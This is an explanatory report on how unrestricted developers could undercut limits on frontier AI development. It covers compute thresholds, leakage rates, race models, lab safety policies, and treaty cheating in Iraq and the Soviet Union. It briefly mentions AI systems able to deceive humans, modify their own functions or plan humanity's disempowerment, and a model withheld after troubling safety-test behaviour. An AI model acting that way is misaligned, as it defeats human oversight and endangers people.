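# How restricted AI development can be bypassed by unrestricted developers, and what could prevent it

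## What is a restricted track, and how can it be bypassed?

A restricted track is AI development under limits on its speed, scale, methods or the type of system it may produce. A company can set such limits for itself, a legislature can write them into law, or several states can agree on them. An unrestricted actor is a company, state or group that builds AI without accepting the limits, whether openly or in secret. Every restricted track faces the problem of leakage, which is development outside the track that the restriction causes or that defeats the restriction's purpose. For example, a country that halts its most advanced projects gains little if the same work continues abroad a few months behind.

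### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developers build it using specialized chips, algorithms, data and a fairly small group of skilled researchers. The model is a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI far smarter than humans as a danger to human survival.

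During training, an automated process passes enormous amounts of data through the network and gradually adjusts its parameters to improve the output. Pre-training is the general first stage, and post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. Running a finished model is called inference. A user sends a question and the chips compute an answer without changing the parameters. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips with one long job, while inference consists of many small jobs. The same chips can do both, so an inspector who finds a building full of them does not yet know whether its owner is serving customers or training a new model.

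Compute is the computing power that goes into either activity. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. To compare different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia data-center chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI agreement on the book website If Anyone Builds It, rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), or a little over three weeks if they worked at half their rated speed.

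Most proposed rules target compute because the other ingredients of AI development are hard to count. People can copy algorithms and data, and researchers can move abroad. AI chips are expensive physical objects, a few companies make nearly all of them, and frontier training takes thousands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also argues that a regulator can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities require an existing model and cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which extra rules apply, and the European Commission can update it without full parliamentary approval.

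A threshold like this is still only a proxy for danger, and better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute.

### Four kinds of restricted track

The simplest restricted track is a voluntary limit that a company sets for itself and is free to change. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed a letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites that letter and remarks by the heads of two leading labs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies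 were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favored trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Both made their support conditional on others also holding back, which is the leakage problem from a company's perspective.

A national law removes that freedom for everyone under its jurisdiction. The broadest recent attempt in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both and pause advanced AI development until a new federal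 Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to file plans before starting work and win approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by December 2, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. President Trump, whose signature it would ordinarily need, opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI and describes development as a race that the United States is winning. Leakage has already come up in the debate. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without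 an international agreement. The bill addresses this by instructing the new department to work with the State Department to seek one.

In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a cruder measure. His U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. It would also put export controls on advanced chips bound for countries without comparable protections, so that the hardware could not be sent there instead.

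An agreement among states can extend a restricted track across borders. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit the largest training runs, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and keep current AI applications available. The halt might last for decades. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

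The fourth kind of track limits the type of system. A government might permit "tool" AI, which answers a question or performs a bounded task when a person asks, and forbid agents that pursue goals over many steps on their own. The Sanders–Casar bill would put a limit of this kind into national law. It would ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six characteristics it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

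Limits by type avoid the weakness of a compute threshold, since a small model with a forbidden ability is as illegal as a large one, but the forbidden types are hard to define. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill, points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research, both of which are traits the bill lists. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already sell. This is a strong objection, because far more people would have a reason to evade a ban on products in daily use than a ban on something nobody has built. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might attract Republicans.

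The kinds of track can also overlap in the other direction. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It bases its restrictions on compute, but the governing council can approve exceptions by a two-thirds vote for particular types of AI, such as those for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

### Where four proposals draw the line

A rule based on compute needs a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four specify one. These are the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The figures for the last two come from *How to Catch a GPU*, and the conversions into H100-equivalents use the 990 trillion operations a second given above.

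| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training above | Rules on computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | License above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
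| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | License above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100-equivalents), ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The compute threshold for the strictest ban is a thousand times lower than for the loosest. Two models from 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI agreement would prohibit anyone from training either of them again, while the two looser proposals would let a licensed developer use 200 times as much compute as gpt-oss-120B took. Scher and colleagues defend their low threshold by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

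A low compute threshold is harder to enforce because more organizations could cross it. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take a million H100s, which only a handful of companies and governments could assemble.

The figure of 16 H100-equivalents follows from similar arithmetic. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own them. Running at full capacity, they would take two years to reach the level of training that MIRI's draft treaty bans. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires approval, in about a week, and the separate limit on post-training in about ten weeks. The registration rule therefore works well against secretly training a large new model, but less well against further training of an existing one. That matters because the draft counts any additional training of a model older than the treaty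 as post-training. The draft describes all of these numbers as best guesses that need further study.

A developer may train a model between the two MIRI thresholds, but only under supervision. The government concerned must report the run in advance, with the full training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the international agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities emerge.

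### Three ways round a restriction

A restriction can itself cause development elsewhere, which is leakage in the narrowest sense. A company barred from a project at home may open a laboratory in a country without the rule, or its researchers may leave and take their knowledge with them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the Scher agreement, considers the loss of researchers especially serious because so few people can advance the frontier that even a handful would greatly strengthen a program abroad. Commercial pressure also favors development elsewhere, because firms with no compliance costs can undercut those that have them. The disadvantaged firms then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining an agreement.

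Developers who never accepted the restriction can also carry on where they are, as planned, while the restricted side loses its lead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced this on the rest of the world, they expected the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years. These rough figures are based on the gaps between models at the time, and they cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier. The further distance to superintelligence is unknown. According to the MIRI team, partial restraint also leaves the work to less careful developers, because those who stop are likely to be the careful ones.

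The last route is cheating by those who accepted the limit. A government might keep some of its chips off the register, or a company might use registered chips for a forbidden training run while reporting ordinary customer traffic. Such a project damages the track even before it produces anything, because a state that suspects its rivals of cheating has less reason to keep its own promise. A member state can also combine cheating with relocation by secretly supporting research in a country outside the agreement.

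Each route calls for a different remedy. Inspecting every data center in a member state would not stop a non-member, and even a perfect export ban would not affect chips that a cheating member already owns. To prevent relocation, the MIRI team proposes barring citizens and companies of member states from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. It would deny chips to outsiders and reward those who join, with sanctions and ultimately sabotage in reserve. Verification, meaning checks that do not depend on trust, addresses cheating by members.

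Which route matters most depends on the track. A single company's pledge is most vulnerable to competitors who made no such promise. A national law adds the risk that the country's own firms and researchers leave. If an agreement included every country with significant computing capacity, those two risks would shrink and secret cheating would become the main concern.

### The three tasks of enforcement

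For agreements that rely on controlling hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that computing capacity must be under control wherever there is enough of it to break the agreement. They derive three tasks from this principle.

1. **Keep new chips inside the monitored system.** Authorities follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, a site whose chips the owner has reported to the monitoring authority. The task succeeds when no combination of new chips above the threshold ends up anywhere else.
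2. **Find chips outside the system.** Owners declare most existing chips when the agreement begins, and the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It gives states 120 days to gather theirs into declared sites. Authorities then have to look for whatever somebody failed to declare, and bring it under monitoring or dismantle it.
3. **Stop misuse of chips within the system.** Inspectors, cameras and technical checks establish that a declared data center is doing permitted work. If they cannot establish it, the authority can have the chips switched off.

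If no new chips leak from production, the search for hidden chips becomes much smaller. It covers only chips that existed when the agreement started, and those wear out and become obsolete. If new chips did leak, the search would never end.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first task to fail as thresholds are lowered, because a small facility looks like any other building. The literature also offers the fewest measures for this task. Koopmanschap and Barten list 8, compared with 11 for keeping new chips inside the system and 15 against misuse of declared chips. The proposals of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues would both ban training above a fixed line, but neither includes any of the 8. A regime built on either proposal would have to add a way to find undeclared chips, or it would supervise only the compute its members declared.

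The three tasks concern specialized AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone detects a violation. The tasks also do not cover researchers who emigrate or the algorithms they develop on small machines. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their chip controls with direct restrictions on research, which they would police through interviews and whistleblowers. A limit on the type of system needs a further check, because counting chips and operations does not show whether a model can deceive people or automate AI research.

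## Does holding back in one place lead others to build more?

The leakage rate, a measure from climate economics, is the growth in activity that a restriction causes outside its boundary, divided by the reduction inside. If restricted developers cut their work by 100 units and others add 30 units as a result, the leakage rate is 30% and the world total falls by 70 units. At 100% the restriction has only moved the work, and above 100% it has increased the total. The rate can be negative if outsiders also cut back because they relied on results that the restricted developers no longer produce.

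Both numbers are differences from what would have happened without the restriction. If outsiders had planned to add 50 units but add 80, only the extra 30 count toward the rate. The other 50 may still defeat the restriction's purpose, but the restriction did not cause them.

### What carbon leakage suggests

There is no established estimate of the leakage rate for AI. The nearest evidence concerns carbon leakage, the rise in emissions abroad when one group of countries limits its own. Most estimates come from computer models of the world economy. Researchers run a model with and without a carbon price in some countries, then compare emissions everywhere else. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion collected 310 estimates from 25 studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (2014). Typical leakage rates ran from 5% to 25%, with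 a mean of 14%. When the simulated policy also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the mean fell to 6%.

The answer depends heavily on what a modeler assumes about industry. In *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (2005), Mustafa Babiker let energy-intensive firms relocate freely and gave larger producers lower costs. In one case, leakage reached 130%, meaning that emissions elsewhere rose by more than the policy cut them, so global emissions increased. Frontier AI looks more like Babiker's industries than like an average sector, because a few large developers spread huge fixed costs over many customers.

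Observed leakage has mostly been milder. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence in trade flows that Europe's emissions trading system had caused any. However, carbon costs were small for most manufacturers, and many firms received free permits. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2015) found that commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, raised countries' imports of embodied carbon from countries without commitments by about 8%. A weak restriction gives firms little reason to move, so we can infer little from these results about a rule that outlaws a company's main project.

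Two effects in the models have counterparts in AI. Customers and investment can move to producers who don't bear the extra cost, and lower demand for fuel in the restricted countries makes fuel cheaper everywhere else. The second effect could also occur with chips. If American developers stopped buying them and there were no export controls, manufacturers would look for other customers and might have to lower their prices. Sanders's proposed data center moratorium included export controls largely for this reason.

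A more basic problem with the comparison is that climate damage depends on total carbon dioxide emissions, wherever they come from, while with AI the date of the first dangerous system may matter more than the total amount of work. Suppose that building such a system takes 25 units of work in a single project. If 30 displaced units are spread evenly over six foreign laboratories, each gets five and none comes close. If one laboratory gets all 30, it succeeds, even though the leakage rate is 30% in both cases.

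### How much time does a restriction buy?

When a restriction is meant to postpone a dangerous system, the length of the delay is a more useful measure. Suppose the leading developer is R months from building the system, and the best unrestricted developer is L months behind the leader. Without a restriction, the system arrives in R months. If the leader stops and the unrestricted developer keeps its pace, the system arrives in R + L months. The delay is therefore L months, no matter how large R is.

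Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the lag after a pause by the United States alone would be about six months. The table shows how the delay changes with the follower's speed, using that estimate as L and assuming for illustration that the leader is 24 months from a dangerous system.

| What the follower does after the leader stops | Dangerous system arrives in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
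| Keeps its pace | 30 | 6 months |
| Catches up in 6 months, then advances at half speed with nobody to copy | 54 | 30 months |
| Works 20% faster throughout, with money and staff from the leader | 25 | 1 month |
| Works 25% faster throughout | 24 | None |
| Works 50% faster throughout | 20 | The system arrives 4 months early |

The speed-up that cancels the delay is L divided by R, which in the example is 6/24, or 25%. If the dangerous system were 60 months away, a 10% speed-up would cancel the same six-month lag, because the follower would have longer to benefit from it. But a follower that depends on copying would also be slowed for longer. An early pause by one country could therefore do more good or more harm than a late one.

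A pause is more likely to delay the system if a wider coalition joins it. Scher and colleagues' estimate implies that outsiders would be about 24 months behind if the United States and China paused together. If the two countries were themselves 24 months from building the system, outsiders would have to double their speed to cancel the delay.

The leader also does not need to stop completely to gain the six months. At four-fifths of its normal speed, it would take 30 months to do 24 months' work and would finish at the same time as the follower. Slowing further would put the follower ahead and gain no more time unless the follower slowed too. Proposals to "pace" development rely on this arithmetic, which assumes that the leader knows how far behind the follower is. That lag varies with the ability measured, and the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is only a rough estimate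 of it.

### Why a smaller lead can mean less safety

The delay calculation assumes that every developer is equally careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, drops that assumption. It presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

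A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin D and chooses safety level s. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which is also roughly its expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The second team is therefore better off staying back as long as s is no greater than D divided by enmity. The leader can choose safety up to that limit, or up to the maximum of 1 if that is lower, before its rival benefits from reducing safety to overtake it.

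If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's margin is 0.4, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If the leader drops out, the margin between the remaining two is 0.05, so the new leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A restriction that binds only the front-runner can therefore leave a closer and more dangerous race. Reducing enmity makes the race safer. At an enmity of 0.1, the new leader in the same two-team race would choose a safety level of 0.5.

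These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model doesn't include time, so it leaves out any delay gained when the leader withdraws, and its teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that more information about capabilities increases it too, because a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to take risks. The finding about information applies to a race without rules, so it is not an argument against checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it.

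### One willing developer is enough

Development can continue even if nobody is greedy or hostile. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step alone, and each judges the harm with some error, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them underestimates the harm enough to act. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic judgment in the group.

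If each of n actors independently has a probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 actors at 5% each, that probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five actors it is 23%, and with 100 it is more than 99%. To keep it below 10% with 20 actors, each actor's probability would have to fall to about 0.5%.

A restriction can therefore work by reducing the number of actors able to build a dangerous system, as well as by persuading those who can build one not to. Cutting the group from 20 to five lowers the risk about as much as cutting each actor's probability of building one from 5% to 1.3%. Limits on chips are meant to reduce the number of actors, though cheaper computing and better methods raise it again.

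The formula overstates the danger when developers' judgments are not independent. Developers read the same research and may share the same doubts, and one that sees every other laboratory abstaining has reason to wonder whether it has missed something. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which an actor gives weight to the group's view before acting alone, for example by going ahead only if a majority would. This helps only with actors who want to avoid the harm, not with a government that expects to gain from it.

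### The argument that a pause backfires

Some critics think a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. They expect that governments would adopt only a partial pause, and that work would move to countries and secret laboratories that care less about safety. Safety researchers would have only outdated models to study, and capabilities would increase sharply once the pause ended. Some critics also argue that the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban would themselves be dangerous. These claims are largely independent, and some are stronger than others.

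It is realistic to assume that a pause would cover only some countries, since a national law binds just one, but partial coverage alone does not make a pause backfire. In the example above, a national pause still gains some time unless developers outside it speed up by a quarter or more. Critics expect them to speed up, because governments outside the pause would see a chance to get ahead and invest more. Supporters answer that this describes a failed pause, and that the remedy is to bring in more countries. That is a reasonable defense of a global agreement, but it is of little use to a legislator who can vote only on a national bill.

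Even a narrow agreement among the few states able to build frontier systems may not last. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze unless it could verify that the other was complying. He thinks American chip controls caused capability to migrate to China. Restricting one supplier also removes little danger if others offer the same capability. Amir cites a June 2026 US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to disable its strongest models for every user. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order.

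Amir's case depends on his claim that nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect a reactor. That is true of a file of parameters, which fits on a few disks. But frontier models are trained in data centers, which are large industrial sites, and supporters of a pause argue that these are no harder to control than nuclear material. If verification works as well as they hope, most of his objection no longer holds.

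Advocates of restriction partly accept that less careful developers would take over, and the MIRI team makes the same point about partial restraint. No one knows how many researchers would leave. Researchers can move more easily than a steel mill can, and those willing to work remotely for a foreign laboratory would not have to move at all, so the carbon evidence is a poor guide to this kind of leakage.

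The claim about safety research has weakened since critics made it in 2023, when a pause would have confined researchers to models like GPT-4. They argued that alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended, advances by testing ideas on real systems and correcting the failures. A pause today would leave researchers with far stronger models to test. It could also allow smaller experiments, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused its largest planned training run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale training to assess how its models behaved, and moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. The critics' argument still applies to failures that appear only in models more capable than any that exist.

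Critics fear a leap at the end of a pause because of what they call a hardware overhang. If a pause stops training but chips keep improving, developers can use all the accumulated computing power as soon as the pause ends. If the computing performance that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only about 15% in six months. The overhang is therefore a problem for long pauses, particularly those that don't limit chip production and that end abruptly. Supporters reply that a proper pause would cover hardware and end only when countries agreed that it was safe to continue. Either condition would be hard to meet if outsiders were about to catch up.

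On balance, the argument is strongest against a long national pause that does not restrict chips or foreign competitors. It is much weaker against a short pause by a developer with a clear lead, or against a longer pause that covers the main competitors and their hardware.

### What companies promise when rivals do not hold back

The leading companies' own safety rules take this problem into account. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* set capability levels and the safeguards that each required, and it included an unconditional pledge to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

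Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic justifies this with a version of the backfire argument. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

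An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay development. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or would come with automated research doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions and delay until it has done so. If a competitor has a better safeguard that would cost no more to copy, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not necessarily have to delay.

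Anthropic has promised to delay development for safety, but for no longer than its lead over competitors. The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that most worries people about leakage. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. When a rival is close and commercial pressure is greatest, the company therefore decides for itself whether to pause.

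OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a fixed standard but allows exceptions. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it added that it may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

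The conditions limit how far OpenAI could follow a reckless competitor, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. If two companies had clauses like this one, each could cite the other's last relaxation to justify its next, and their requirements could keep loosening. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended its security measures to the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed similar protocols.

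### What happened when OpenAI held back

In 2026, OpenAI took more precautions than the rival clause would suggest. In August it disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had already paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The new monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covered. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power for other work.

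On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and could carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI withheld it without any binding promise from its rivals to do the same.

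The episode shows that a company under heavy competition can hold back a nearly finished product. It is weaker evidence about a long halt, because OpenAI withheld one model but kept developing others, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). A setback of a month or two is small compared with a six-month lag.

OpenAI has meanwhile asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, commits it to slowing or stopping work that it cannot make safe enough, and calls for shared standards on when every developer should do so. He also warns against federal rules that drive innovation overseas. That month, Amodei separately urged the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier".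 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

Competition law hinders a fuller agreement because rivals that jointly limit output risk prosecution as a cartel. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. The European Union cannot offer an equivalent because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have nevertheless discussed creating an industry standards body, according to 李's report from Chinese financial media, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, which cites The Information. Altman stressed in the same period that pacing development does not mean stopping it.

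On November 30 OpenAI published a more specific plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds before going further. OpenAI argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has also published how its models' scores on a standard measure of text prediction changed over time, to help establish a common yardstick. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, such openness makes a race without rules more dangerous, so its value depends on whether an agreement follows. OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

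## What happened when other dangerous technologies were restricted?

Rules against nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and gene-edited babies have all been secretly broken, respectively by a dictatorship, a superpower, a group of factories and a single scientist. The countries involved had all accepted the rules, so these cases are mainly about cheating by those already under restrictions. They give some idea of how long cheating can last and what ends it.

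### Iraq's hidden nuclear program

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear powers and commits all other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it has gone missing. Iraq was a member, and inspectors visited its main research center at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former inspector, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site.

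In late 1981 Iraq secretly decided to enrich uranium to the concentration needed for a bomb. Davis and Kay (1992), who both served on inspection teams after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors visited. The IAEA had the power to demand special inspections elsewhere but had never used it, and there is no record of any government asking it to in Iraq. Intelligence agencies had also discounted the enrichment method Iraq chose, because the United States had abandoned it decades earlier.

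Iraq's defeat in the war exposed the program. The UN Security Council demanded full access, but the first inspection team, in May 1991, found only stripped and wrecked buildings. The team noticed, though, that one site had a far larger electricity supply than its declared purpose required. A defector then described the program, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews moving large equipment. On June 28 inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying the equipment away. Nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment work, along with nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

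Iraq's main program stayed hidden for almost ten years, and one part of it stayed hidden longer. In August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring. The outside world learned of this only after a senior general defected in August 1995, according to Albright (1997) in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

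The IAEA and its members spent five years rethinking the inspection system and in 1997 agreed on a remedy, the Additional Protocol, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*. A state that accepts the protocol declares more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit almost any suspicious location, usually with 24 hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, and in June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA (2025). A year later, the agency had given its fullest assurance, which covers hidden as well as declared material, for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Iran's lack of cooperation had meanwhile left inspectors unable to verify its highly enriched uranium.

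Baker's (2023) review of nuclear inspections, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the older inspections missed. Baker knows of no major failure in a state that had also accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but few such states have tried to cheat, so there is little evidence of whether the protocol can expose a secret weapons program. The IAEA also still relies on others to tell it where to look. It has investigated hidden facilities in four countries. Tips from intelligence agencies prompted the search in three of them, and the search in the fourth, Iraq, followed its defeat in the Gulf War.

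No country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Apart from the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, five countries have built them outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. Inspections have therefore restrained members fairly well but have done nothing to stop states that stayed out.

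### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to a University of Maryland account.

The Soviet Union was already starting a massive expansion of its program when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Nearly 50 institutes and production sites worked on weapons under civilian cover, many of them within Biopreparat, a supposedly pharmaceutical organization. Five military facilities also worked on weapons, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology).

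The one strong warning came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and because the convention gave nobody a right to inspect the site, the dispute lasted more than a decade. The truth about the program began to emerge 17 years after the signing, in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

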